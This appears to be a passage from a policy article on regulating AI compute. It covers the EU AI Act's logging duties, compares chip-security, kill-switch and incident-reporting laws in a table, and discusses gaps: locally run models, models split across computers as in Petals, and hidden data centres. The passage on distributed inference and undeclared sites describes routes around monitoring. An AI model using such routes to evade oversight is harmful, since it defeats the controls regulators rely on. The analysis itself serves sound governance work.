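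The European Union's AI Act explicitly requires logging only for "high-risk" systems (Article 12), such as those that rank job applicants or mark exams. These systems must automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor the system's operation, and companies must keep the logs for at least six months. The law does not generally require them to record the full text of every exchange, nor does it require hashes, signatures or special hardware. An ordinary chatbot is not high-risk merely because it could give dangerous advice. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for most of these uses.

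The act has separate rules for the largest general-purpose models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and the model's developer has to report serious incidents.

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Message content | Chip location | Reporting or logs | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | In the defence bill, awaiting final votes | No | Yes, for exported chips | Possible reports of failed checks | No |
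| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | No screening duty | No | Incident reports | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Only through the company's safety plan | No | Incident reports | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Adopted; the Commission proposed a delay | Only where a relevant event includes it | No | Event logs | No |

A law that required hardware to inspect messages would go much further than any of these and meet stronger objections. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to surveillance of communications, and notes that lawyers have not settled how much of it European privacy law allows. People who support limits on training very large models may not want a device to read their questions.

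### Models and machines beyond reach

A company's guard, log and account checks don't cover a model that somebody has downloaded. Ansari sees no shared way to monitor a model that runs entirely on a user's own computer, and concludes that only controls on the chip itself might still work.

An embedded off-switch could restrict that computer, because its chip would need a licence to run any model. But Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, and the June version of the Chip Security Act does not require security mechanisms for chips that are neither designed nor marketed for AI data centres. Requiring licences for home computers would affect millions of harmless users. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests that future licences might be valid only for particular model weights. On consumer chips, such licences could stop people from running a dangerous model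 at home, but whoever issued them would also decide which harmless models people could use.

People can also split a large model among many ordinary computers in different countries, as the Petals network does. Each computer handles only part of a request, so neither its owner nor the local government can inspect a complete exchange.

Undeclared data centres are a problem even when they are fairly small. At the speed assumed for Cankaya's example site, 1,000 GPUs could generate about 4,000 replies of 500 tokens every second, or roughly 350 million a day. A site of that size is smaller than those the six layers are meant to cover, but it is more than enough for a criminal service or a propaganda campaign. Taps and power meters work only at sites that inspectors know about. Inspectors would need whistleblowers, intelligence or satellite images to find a hidden one.

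Records of chip sales could help investigators. The June version of the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department keep a list of exported chips with their locations and users. Investigators could then start with any group of chips that had stopped responding to location checks. The list would leave out chips inside the United States and those that Chinese companies make for their own market.
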